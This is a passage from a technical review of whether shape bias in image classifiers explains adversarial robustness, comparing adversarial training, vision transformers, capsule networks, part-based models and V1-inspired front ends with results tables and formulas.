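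| Training | Shape bias | No attack | PGD, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 12.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Modern recipe | 0.17 | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 40.4% |
| Noise training | 0.51 | 67.2% | 48.3% |
| NoisyMix | 0.32 | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 0.45 | 72.0% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 52.6% |

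The network with the highest shape bias in the collection had the lowest accuracy under attack, partly because it is worse on ordinary photographs. But it also kept a smaller share of its normal accuracy, about 20% compared with 24% for the ordinary network. The modern recipe more than doubled accuracy under attack while making the network slightly more dependent on texture.

The most robust networks had a shape bias near 0.5, and Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best. They also warn that this could be a coincidence, since all the top performers were adversarially trained. The table supports the warning. The network trained with a budget of 8/255 has a much higher shape bias and a lower score, but its score is low because it mislabels nearly half of all unattacked photographs. The attack lowered its accuracy by only 2 points. Networks trained against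 small perturbations do better under an attack of 0.5/255 because they remain more accurate on ordinary pictures, and their shape bias happens to be around 0.5. With a larger test budget, networks trained with larger budgets would probably have scored best, and their shape bias is higher.

Adversarial training can also add robustness with hardly any change in shape bias. With an L2 budget of only 0.03, it raised accuracy under attack from 18.9% to 40.1%, while shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.24. None of the stylised or blended pictures raised accuracy under attack by as much.

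Among the networks without adversarial training, the two that withstood the attack best had both trained on noisy pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise barely helps, but they used noise of the same size as the attack. A network that tolerates strong random noise can be expected to tolerate perturbations fitted to it that are many times weaker, and 0.5/255 is very weak. Like the contrast filter in the developmental diet, noise makes faint patterns unreliable during training, which encourages a network to ignore them whether they belong to a texture or an outline.

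## What adversarial training does to shape and texture

Training networks to use shape has done little to protect them from adversarial attacks. Researchers have also run the reverse test, making networks robust and checking whether they then rely more on shape. If reliance on texture makes networks fragile, robust networks should rely on it less. The first results supported this prediction.

### Robust networks on altered pictures

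Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, a dataset of about 30,000 photographs of everyday objects. For each dataset they trained nine networks adversarially, with different attacks and budgets, and one normally. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and a less accurate network might behave differently for that reason alone. They therefore added a normally trained network and stopped its training early, when it was about as accurate as the adversarially trained ones.

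The researchers first mapped which pixels most influenced each answer. In the robust networks these pixels lay mostly along the contours of objects, while in the standard networks they were scattered. The researchers then used style transfer to change the pictures' textures. On Tiny ImageNet, the network trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255 still recognised 18.8% of the pictures it had recognised before the change, compared with 7.3% for the standard network and 7.2% for the undertrained one. Robust networks also tended to lose more accuracy than standard ones when the pictures were cut into tiles and shuffled.

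Robustness and tolerance of new textures did not always go together. One Tiny ImageNet network was trained only on single-step attacks of 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD with the same budget was 0.01%, no better than the standard network's. Yet it recognised 15.1% of the stylised pictures, so it had made most of the apparent move towards shape.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. They trained a robust version of each on PGD attacks with an L2 budget of 3. The table shows the standard network's result before each arrow and the robust network's after it. The first row gives shape bias, and the other rows give accuracy on altered photographs whose originals both networks had labelled correctly.

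| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias on cue-conflict images | 26.4% → 65.3% | 25.1% → 65.6% | 22.2% → 70.4% |
| Shuffled tiles | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Stylised | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Pure black and white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |
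| Common corruptions | 35.1% → 44.9% | 58.3% → 38.8% | 56.9% → 48.8% |

Average shape bias rose from about 25% to 67%, a larger change than most training designed to promote shape has achieved. The robust networks also did better on silhouettes, although the best recognised fewer than one in four. On common corruptions, AlexNet improved and the other two networks got worse. The larger losses on shuffled tiles are consistent with a greater reliance on the arrangement of parts, but the false edges between tiles might also disrupt a network that relies more on contours.

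Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, found the same shift towards shape with L-infinity budgets and in vision transformers. After training with a budget of 4/255, ResNet-50 named the shape in 43% of all cue-conflict images, up from 17%. XCiT-S12, a small transformer, rose from 26% to 47%.

Their other tests give weaker evidence of a general improvement in shape recognition. ResNet-50's accuracy on silhouettes rose from 48% to 59%, but it hardly changed on edge drawings (24% to 26%) or sketches (61.3% to 60.5%). People scored 87% on the edge drawings and 92% on the sketches. A network that had become better at recognising shape should have improved on both, because line drawings contain little besides shape.

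### What changes inside the network

Chen and colleagues also measured the roughness of the filters by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Adversarial training lowered the average from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. A smooth filter averages neighbouring pixels, so much of any pixel-by-pixel noise cancels out. When the researchers added random noise to photographs, the responses of standard AlexNet's first layer became rougher, while those of the robust version hardly changed. ResNet-50's first-layer filters also became smoother, but the average over all its layers rose slightly, from 18 to 20.

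They then used Network Dissection, a method for finding out what individual units in a network respond to. It uses pictures in which people have marked the regions that show a dog, a ceiling, stripes and so on. The method scores how well each marked region matches the region where a unit responds strongly, by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. It then labels each unit with the concept that scores highest.

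Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the number of units for objects and their parts, although a network that had learned to recognise objects by their overall shape might be expected to have more. In GoogLeNet, the number of units for objects fell by 20% and the number for parts by 26%, while units for textures increased by 34% and those for colours doubled. AlexNet lost 30 units for dogs and gained 40 for sky. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures, which also has a high shape bias, changed in a similar way.

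These names are rough, because even the best match can be poor. One AlexNet unit, named "spiralled" based on a score of 0.057, responded to car wheels and clocks. So Chen and colleagues also switched off units one at a time and counted how many cue-conflict answers changed. Switching off a texture unit changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers in standard AlexNet, but about equal numbers of each in the robust version. The robust network seems to reach its shape answers using simple, low-level patterns that it also uses for texture.

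### A newer test finds no shift

Kim and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images and on REFINED-BIAS, their newer benchmark, in which each picture contains only one cue. The networks' preference for shape differed significantly from the standard network's on the cue-conflict images ($p = 5.19 \times 10^{-5}$) but not on REFINED-BIAS ($p = 0.489$). The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if adversarial training had no effect. The table shows some of the networks.

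| Training budget | Shape bias, cue-conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 0.22 | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| L2, 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.665 | 0.547 |
| L-infinity, 0.5/255 | 0.41 | 0.602 | 0.538 |
| L2, 1 | 0.53 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| L2, 3 | 0.69 | 0.492 | 0.498 |
| L2, 5 | 0.74 | 0.429 | 0.503 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.74 | 0.527 | 0.504 |

The network trained with an L2 budget of 5 has one of the highest shape biases in the table but the lowest shape sensitivity. Only the two networks with the weakest adversarial training became better at recognising shapes, and their shape bias rose least. None of the 12 networks gained texture sensitivity.

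Robust networks are worse at most things, so we would expect them to lose some sensitivity. Gavrikov and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 3 has an ImageNet accuracy of 62.8%, which is 83% of the standard network's. In Kim and colleagues' test, the network trained with that budget had 87% of the standard network's shape sensitivity and 88% of its texture sensitivity. Adjusting for the general loss of accuracy therefore doesn't reveal a shift towards shape.

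A $p$-value of 0.489 doesn't rule out an effect, and the result depends on which objects are used. With less distinctive categories, which Kim and colleagues consider unreliable, adversarial training changed the networks' preference significantly ($p = 0.006$). The sensitivity scores, however, are consistent with Doshi and colleagues' finding that adversarial training leaves the anagram score flat.

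Lu and colleagues found something similar using pictures of scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape, such as a cat. Networks trained on the developmental diet grouped these pictures by the hidden shape, while an adversarially trained network, like an ordinary one, grouped them mainly by the kind of scene.

### How ignoring detail can raise shape bias

A cue-conflict image sets two cues against each other, so a network can move towards shape just by losing some of its evidence for texture. Suppose a network has evidence of strength $s$ for the shape and $t$ for the texture, and gives whichever answer is stronger. Adversarial training multiplies the first by $a$ and the second by $b$. The network then answers with the shape if

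$$a\,s > b\,t$$

Suppose a standard network sees a picture of a cat with elephant skin, with shape evidence $s = 2$ and texture evidence $t = 3$, and calls it an elephant. If adversarial training leaves 90% of the shape evidence and half of the texture evidence, the two fall to 1.8 and 1.5, and the answer changes to "cat" even though the evidence for the cat is weaker than before. Hermann and colleagues showed that an ordinary ResNet-50 already contains shape information that it hardly uses, so a large rise in shape answers doesn't require any new ability.

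Gavrikov and colleagues propose that adversarially trained networks lose fine detail. Textures contain much of this detail, while an object's coarse outline survives without it. Wolff and colleagues showed that losing fine detail can produce a large shape bias, since blurring the test pictures gave an ordinarily trained network a human level of shape bias. Zhang and Zhu's results also support the idea. On Caltech-256 photographs with the fine detail removed, a robust network kept 71.1% of its correct answers and a standard one kept 15.8%. On photographs with only the fine detail left, the robust network kept 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%. The undertrained network behaved like the standard one in both tests.

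The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests, adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures without fine detail (39.0% to 38.5%) and lowered it only slightly on pictures without coarse detail (33.7% to 30.7%). They acknowledge that frequency doesn't explain all their results, such as the finding that adversarial training made stylised pictures easier to recognise for convolutional networks but harder for the small transformer.

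How faint a feature is may matter at least as much as how fine it is. Fog and low contrast make an object's outline fainter without moving it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 64% to 4% on foggy pictures and from 62% to 3% on low-contrast pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues also found a large drop on low-contrast pictures, from 84% to 29%, while people scored 66%.

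The perturbation budget may explain why adversarially trained networks struggle in fog. A budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 4/255, and so change the contrast between neighbouring pixels by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. That is too little to erase an outline with a contrast of 0.3, but enough to erase it once fog has reduced its contrast to 0.03. A network that has learned to ignore such small differences will miss the outline in fog, even though its shape is unchanged.

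This account has to explain why texture sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS fell so little. A likely reason is that the benchmark uses bold textures, such as strawberry and cheetah, which remain visible when faint detail is gone. A weakened cue can also still be enough for a correct answer when no other cue competes with it. Nobody has tested this directly, for instance by varying the contrast and coarseness of the textures in a cue-conflict test.

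If the account is right, networks shift towards shape mostly as a by-product of learning to ignore what an attacker can change. Robust networks would then be poor evidence that relying on texture makes networks easy to fool, because they have become much harder to fool without becoming much better at recognising shapes.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Wei Dai argued that adversarial training merely treats symptoms and leaves a network's underlying bias unchanged. The changes in filters and hidden units show that the training does more than make a network memorise a list of attacks. Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations made with robust networks can change what people see also supports this. But other evidence suggests that the underlying bias persists. Kamath and colleagues' robust network lost all its robustness when they retrained it on rotated pictures. Chen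 and colleagues found that a network trained on stylised pictures preferred texture again, at 79.7%, after retraining on ordinary photographs.

A patch should also fail against attacks it was not designed for. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that adversarial training can overfit to particular types of attack. In Zhang and Zhu's results, for example, the Tiny ImageNet network trained on single-step attacks had no protection against PGD, which uses the same budget but searches better. A larger budget can also defeat the training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a budget of 1/255 was 7.5% accurate under attacks of 8/255, compared with 44.8% for a network trained at 8/255.

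Engstrom and colleagues found that training against pixel perturbations barely helps networks resist rotations and shifts. Zhang and Zhu later tried the reverse, training networks on the smooth deformations devised by Xiao and colleagues. These networks resisted PGD no better than standard ones, and the pixels that influenced their answers did not concentrate along contours as they had after PGD training. So the move towards contours comes from training against pixel perturbations in particular, and defenders of the texture explanation can't treat it as a general effect of making a network more stable.

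Reznik and colleagues tested two robust networks further from their training conditions by searching for pictures that the two confidently labelled differently. Even for pictures to which all ten viewers gave the same label, the networks' labels matched people's only 45% to 55% of the time. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a proposal to build defences that adapt to new types of attack instead of only resisting known ones.

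These failures support part of Dai's complaint, but they aren't evidence for using shape instead. As expected, networks trained to use shape have mostly failed against standard pixel attacks.

### Progress on the standard benchmarks

Adversarial training kept improving on CIFAR-10 for years, which one might not expect if it were only a patch. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. It excludes some kinds of defence so that these attacks give a reliable estimate. The table shows how the best results have changed at a budget of 8/255. The first row is Mądry and colleagues' network, whose accuracy under AutoAttack is slightly below the 46% they reported.

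| | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| October 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| Early 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| Best listed in July 2026 | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The last figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench catalogue with standard ones. The catalogue's newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have turned to other problems. Reznik and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Swin-L, a large vision transformer, correctly labelled 79.7% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs without an attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255.

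Bunzel found that robust models were less accurate on unaltered pictures than standard models with the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

The 73.7% result comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures, made by image generators, and looked for a formula that predicts the loss under attack. For training pictures of perfect quality it takes the form

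$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but the last term, $E$, does not.

According to the formula, earlier record holders had used networks too large for their training data. A network less than a third as large, trained with the same amount of computing, beat the previous record by about one point. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for the study's best network. Better algorithms or architectures could change that estimate, which assumes the kind of network and training used in the study.

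### People under the same attack, and excessive invariance

To see why accuracy should level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong. Three people labelled them and were right about 64% of the time. If people labelled all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy under this attack would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

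This estimate is rough because the three people were members of the research team, CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the three also mislabelled some of the originals. Most importantly, the attack targeted the network, so the figure doesn't show how people would fare against an attack designed for them.

The study also revealed a flaw in the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, most human viewers gave the same answer as the network, even though the benchmark counted it as wrong. One attacked picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to people, but the benchmark still gives credit only for the answer "horse".

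Ignoring changes that alter the object for people is the opposite fault from ordinary adversarial fragility. Jacobsen, Tramèr and colleagues call it excessive invariance, and in 2020 they criticised the pursuit of robustness within a fixed budget on these grounds. To see the conflict, suppose people give two pictures different labels, and no pixel value differs between them by more than $2\epsilon$. The picture halfway between them is then within $\epsilon$ of both. A network that labelled both pictures correctly and withstood every change up to $\epsilon$ would have to give the halfway picture both labels. This is impossible, so the network must fail on at least one of the originals.

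The grey cat on the grey sofa is such a case. An attacker who can erase the cat can also add it to a picture of an empty sofa. A network trained to keep its label under all such changes therefore has to ignore faint cats, including real ones that people can see. The collapse of robust networks in fog may be a mild form of the same fault. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid pictures. If so, adversarial training teaches the network some wrong labels.

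Excessive invariance also occurs without adversarial training. Borji's reversed attack made an ordinary ResNet-18 keep its label on pictures that people could no longer recognise. But adversarial training with a fixed perturbation budget encourages excessive invariance, and a larger budget encourages it more. This is a better reason to call the method a patch than its failure to teach shape, because the training objective doesn't account for whether the object has changed.

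Leaving out the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, but the gap stays at about 17 percentage points. Invalid pictures therefore help explain why neither score reaches 100%, but not why people do better than the network. Part of the gap must exist because the attack targeted only the network.

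## Architectures that build in parts, shape or features of biological vision

Hinton and Kayyam both blame the architecture of convolutional networks, so they see a different kind of network as the remedy. Researchers have tried networks that relate distant patches of an image, find an object's parts before classifying it, copy an early stage of the brain's visual system, or model what each category looks like. If the texture explanation is right, designs that rely more on shape should be harder to fool even without adversarial training.

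### Vision transformers

Self-attention lets a transformer relate distant image patches from the first layer onward, which should make it easier to use an object's overall shape. Transformers tend to favour shape somewhat more than convolutional networks, and several early studies found them harder to attack. But Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these studies compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a transformer of about 86 million, and that the training often differed too.

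Bai and colleagues chose a smaller transformer, DeiT-S, with about 22 million parameters. They trained it and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for the same number of passes through the data, and the two reached almost the same accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 0.001, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At 4/255, about 16 times as large, both networks misclassified every picture. The table also includes versions adversarially trained at 4/255.

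| Network | Training | No attack | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.9% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-S | Ordinary | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Adversarial | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | Adversarial | 66.5% | 35.5% |

The transformer's advantage after adversarial training came from a detail that has nothing to do with shape. ResNet-50 normally passes its responses through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its slope therefore jumps from 0 to 1. DeiT-S uses GELU, which makes the same transition smoothly:

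$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Earlier work had suggested that the jump weakens adversarial training. Giving ResNet-50 the smoother function closed the gap completely.

Bai and colleagues also tried an attack that pastes four textured patches onto a picture, covering at most a tenth of it. Ordinary ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S 47.7%. The transformer's advantage evidently came from its training with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, rather than from a reliance on shape. ResNet-50 trained with CutMix reached 49.1%, and adding a second augmentation method raised this to 52.4%.

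The architecture helped somewhat with shape recognition. DeiT-S recognised 4.7 percentage points more of the stylised ImageNet pictures than ResNet-50, and Bai and colleagues attribute its better results on unfamiliar pictures mainly to self-attention. This improvement did not protect DeiT-S against adversarial perturbations of size 4/255.

Studies disagree about whether the two architectures are equally fragile. *RobustART* (2021) also aligned the training and found transformers more robust to adversarial noise but less robust to natural noise. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that adding ten transformer blocks to a mixed architecture raised robust accuracy from 12.9% to 20.8%. Part of the disagreement is about attack strength, which *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) shows can change the ranking,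 as it does in Bai and colleagues' results. The paper also lists two explanations other researchers have given for why transformers might be more robust, neither of which requires them to recognise objects by shape: they rely less on high frequencies, and their outputs depend more non-linearly on the input.

### ViT-22B and scale

ViT-22B, the transformer from the LessWrong exchange, has 22 billion parameters and a shape bias of 87%, according to Wolff and colleagues. The figure is 96% for people and 60% for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14. Yet ViT-22B's mistakes resemble people's slightly less than OpenCLIP's do, with an error consistency of 0.26 against 0.28. Its strong preference for shape on cue-conflict images therefore does not mean that it gets the same images wrong as people do.

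The 87% doesn't imply robustness either. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures has a shape bias of 81% and was the easiest to fool of Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks. Scale doesn't reliably improve robustness, at least among much smaller transformers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* found that the small model ViT-S/16 was more robust than the larger ViT-B/16, and that pretraining on more data did not improve adversarial robustness unless the models were also adversarially trained.

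Models that combine pictures and text, such as CLIP, can be attacked in a similar way. CLIP turns the picture and each caption into lists of numbers, and chooses the caption whose list has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects that similarity and change the pixels to make the picture more similar to a wrong caption. Blurring the picture first raised OpenCLIP's shape bias to the human level, but it doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker can calculate gradients through the blur too. A decisive test of the effect of scale would be to attack ViT-22B and a similarly trained smaller transformer with the same attack budget, and compare the share of accuracy each keeps.

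### Capsule networks

Capsule networks, which Hinton helped to develop before GLOM, are an attempt to build the arrangement of parts into the network. *RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) describes the purpose of these networks as preserving pose relationships through their levels. A capsule is a group of units whose responses form a vector. The vector's length indicates whether a part is present, and its direction records properties such as position, angle and size.

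Each part then votes on the pose of the whole object. If $u_i$ is the vector for part $i$, a learned matrix $W_{ij}$ turns it into a prediction for object $j$, and the network adds up the predictions:

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i \qquad\qquad v_j = \mathrm{squash}\Big(\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}\Big)$$

The squash function shrinks the total to a length below 1. The weights $c_{ij}$ come from dynamic routing, a procedure that runs for a few rounds and gives more weight to votes that agree with the rest. Suppose an eye and a mouth each cast a vote of length 1 for a face. If both votes imply the same pose, their sum has length 2. If they are perpendicular, it has length 1.41, and if they are opposite, it has length zero. A face with its mouth on its forehead should therefore get a low score, because its parts imply different poses.

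Capsule networks are close to the design suggested by the global-shape version of the texture explanation. But *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) tested their components separately and found that dynamic routing and the transformation by $W_{ij}$ can both reduce robustness. Simple convolutional networks with some of the other components did better. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites a finding that every routing method proposed so far did worse than uniform or random routing. If so, checking for agreement, which was supposed to bring in global shape, did not help.

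Gu and colleagues measured robustness to rotation, stretching and similar changes, to overlapping digits and to changes in the capsules' descriptions, so their results don't directly concern adversarial attacks. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies as showing that capsules have no advantage over ordinary networks against those attacks either. This is unsurprising, since the votes are computed from the pixels through differentiable steps, which lets an attacker adjust the pixels until the parts agree on the wrong object.

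### Naming the parts first

Li, Wang and colleagues built their own network, ROCK, on Biederman's theory that people recognise objects by their components. ROCK first divides the picture into a 28 by 28 grid and labels each cell as background or as a part of a particular category, such as "bird head". For each part it keeps only the largest connected region. It then checks a list of rules written by people, such as that a bird's head should touch its torso. The score for category $c$ is

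$$S_c = \frac{\sum_r N_r\,m_r\,P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if the picture satisfies rule $r$ and 0 otherwise, $P_r$ is the network's total confidence in the two parts, and $N_r$ is how often they touched in the training pictures. Suppose the head touched the torso in 900 training pictures and a wing did so in 300. With confidences of 60 and 40, the bird scores 55. If an attack hides the wing, the score falls only to 45, so the bird may still win.

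Biederman's cup and bucket differ in where the handle joins the cylinder, but the rules cannot express that difference because they record only which parts touch.

Without adversarial training, ROCK was harder to attack than networks of similar size that label the whole picture. On ten categories of everyday objects and animals, AutoAttack at 1/255 left ROCK with 23.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 2.9%. At 2/255 the figures were 5.7% and 0%. With 125 categories, ROCK kept 9.2% at 1/255, compared with 3.5%. ROCK still lost most of its accuracy to perturbations no more than a quarter of the usual size.

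Because ROCK's rules have no gradient, its designers wrote five adaptive attacks that target the part labels or skip the rules, and reported the most damaging. They also tried attacks that use only the network's output, one of which, at 8/255, left ROCK with 52.3% accuracy on the ten categories, against 10.7% for ResNet-50. But ROCK's accuracy was only 8.6% under an adaptive attack at 2/255, so the 52.3% mostly reflects the other attack's failure to find adversarial examples that exist.

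The designers removed the components one at a time to find out which ones helped. The table shows accuracy on the ten categories under the PGD-based attacks.

| Version | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar network that labels the whole picture | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Labels each cell with an object | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Labels each cell with a part | 19.4% | 1.7% |
| Labels parts and applies the weighted rules | 28.2% | 8.6% |

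At 1/255, about 9 of the 23 points gained came from labelling cells with objects, before parts were added. This gives the network 784 labels to learn from per photograph instead of one, so some of the gain may come from richer training. The rules added another 9 points and are the hardest component to test. Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu, who worked on ROCK, later warned that a step without a gradient could have led researchers to overestimate ROCK's robustness.

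ROCK also relied less on texture than ResNet-50 did. When the only possible answers were "person" and "dog", ResNet-50 classified pictures of people with the texture of dogs as "person" 22.8% of the time, and ROCK did so 45.9% of the time. ROCK still classified by texture slightly more often than by shape.

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, avoided non-differentiable rules. In one version of their design, a segmentation network outlines the parts, and a tiny classifier receives five numbers for each part instead of the original image: a confidence score, two coordinates for its centre, and its approximate height and width. An attacker can follow the gradient through the entire system, which makes AutoAttack a much better test.

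The researchers adversarially trained every network they attacked. On 11 broad categories, with perturbations of up to 8/255, ResNet-50 reached 37.7% robust accuracy and the part-based network 39.2%. The gap was much larger on unattacked pictures, where ResNet-50 scored 74.7% and the part-based network 86.5%. The researchers had chosen a version of the part-based network to roughly match ResNet-50's robustness, so its benefit appeared mainly in accuracy on unattacked pictures.

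They also used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, to compare networks with similar ordinary accuracy. At about 91% ordinary accuracy, ResNet-50 classified 7.7% of attacked images correctly and the part-based network 24.1%. Parts can therefore improve the trade-off substantially, although both networks had given up most of their robustness for accuracy.

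The source of the improvement is less clear. Under standard adversarial training without part labels, the same architecture had 39.9% robust accuracy, slightly more than it had with the labels, but the labels raised ordinary accuracy by 8 points. Labels that marked only the centre of each part worked almost as well as full outlines, so precise contours can't have mattered much. The labels may have helped by showing where the parts were, or any extra information about the objects may have helped.

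Sitawarin and colleagues' pictures of successful attacks are a problem for the cure claim. The attacked network often still separated the object from the background and drew its parts in roughly the right shape, but assigned most of them to the wrong animal. The researchers take the surviving outlines as a sign that part shapes are hard to manipulate. But a system that recognises objects by their parts must also identify each part, and an attacker can disrupt that step without changing the arrangement.

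Both designs used small sets of categories because few photographs had part labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, removed that limit by labelling parts in 100 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which took 50 people about 8,000 hours. They trained a segmentation network on these labels and used it to label parts in the remaining photographs. Their classifier is a ResNet-50 with small extra layers that learn to outline parts during training. They discard those layers at test time, leaving an ordinary network that researchers can test properly with standard attacks.

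With adversarial training at 4/255, part labels raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.1% to 39.1%. Each figure comes from 10,000 pictures and is uncertain by about a point either way, so some of this gain could be chance. Average accuracy over four attack settings, which the researchers estimate to within half a point, rose from 19.3% to 20.8%. Even without part labels, their improved training recipe had brought the network above the best earlier ResNet-50 in their comparison, which reached 36.6%. Part labels helped somewhat more against an L2 attack, which the training did not include (21.6% to 24.3%). Adversarial training alone raised error consistency, which measures how closely the network's mistakes match people's, from 0.195 to 0.252, and part labels raised it slightly further, to 0.261.

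### A first layer modelled on the visual cortex

VOneNet, which Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the first layers of a convolutional network with a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of vision where neurons respond to edges and stripes in small regions of the visual field. As *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) explains, training doesn't change the V1 model's filters. The designers draw each filter's orientation, spatial frequency and size at random from values measured in V1.

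Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular position. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The standard model of a complex cell combines two filters, $a$ and $b$, whose waves are a quarter of a cycle apart. A stripe pattern of strength $A$ at position $\varphi$ in the cycle gives

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2} = \sqrt{(A\cos\varphi)^2+(A\sin\varphi)^2} = A$$

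The response is the same wherever the stripes lie. VOneNet then adds random noise that grows with the response, as noise does in real neurons.

The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes the result as a "remarkable improvement in adversarial robustness", but *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found the V1 layer "only slightly robust" under standard attacks, and none of its components worked alone. Mallat's scattering transform with plain Gaussian noise was much more robust, although its design uses no measurements from primates. The gain therefore did not require the particular properties of V1.

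Noise complicates such tests. Suppose the attack shifts each of 10,000 units by 0.3, while noise varies each by about 3. The noise at any single unit is much larger than the attack's shift, but if a later layer adds the units with equal weights, the attack contributes 3,000 and the noise typically only $3\sqrt{10{,}000}=300$. Noise can still disrupt the attacker's search, because every pass through the network gives a different gradient. A test will overestimate the defence if its attack doesn't average the gradient over many passes.

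*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the match with V1 does matter. But it measured robustness on 15 common corruptions at five strengths, so both papers may be right about their own tests. Either way, the V1 layer only detects local edges, so any benefit it brings is poor evidence that global shape improves robustness.

Activity in V1 is also sparse, with only a few neurons responding strongly to any one picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) imitated this in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* with top-k sparsity, which sets all but the strongest responses in each channel to zero. Keeping 10% or 20% of responses gave AlexNet and VGG-16 about as much shape bias as leading transformers, without retraining. They explicitly limit their claim to robustness against misleading textures.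 Testing such a network against adversarial attacks would need care, because the responses set to zero pass no gradient back to the pixels.

### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns what pictures with each label look like, and asks which label best accounts for the picture in front of it. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

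An image generator such as Imagen does not provide $p(x \mid y)$ directly, but one can estimate which label fits best. The program adds noise $\eta$ to the picture, asks the generator to predict that noise given each label in turn, and chooses the label with the smallest average error:

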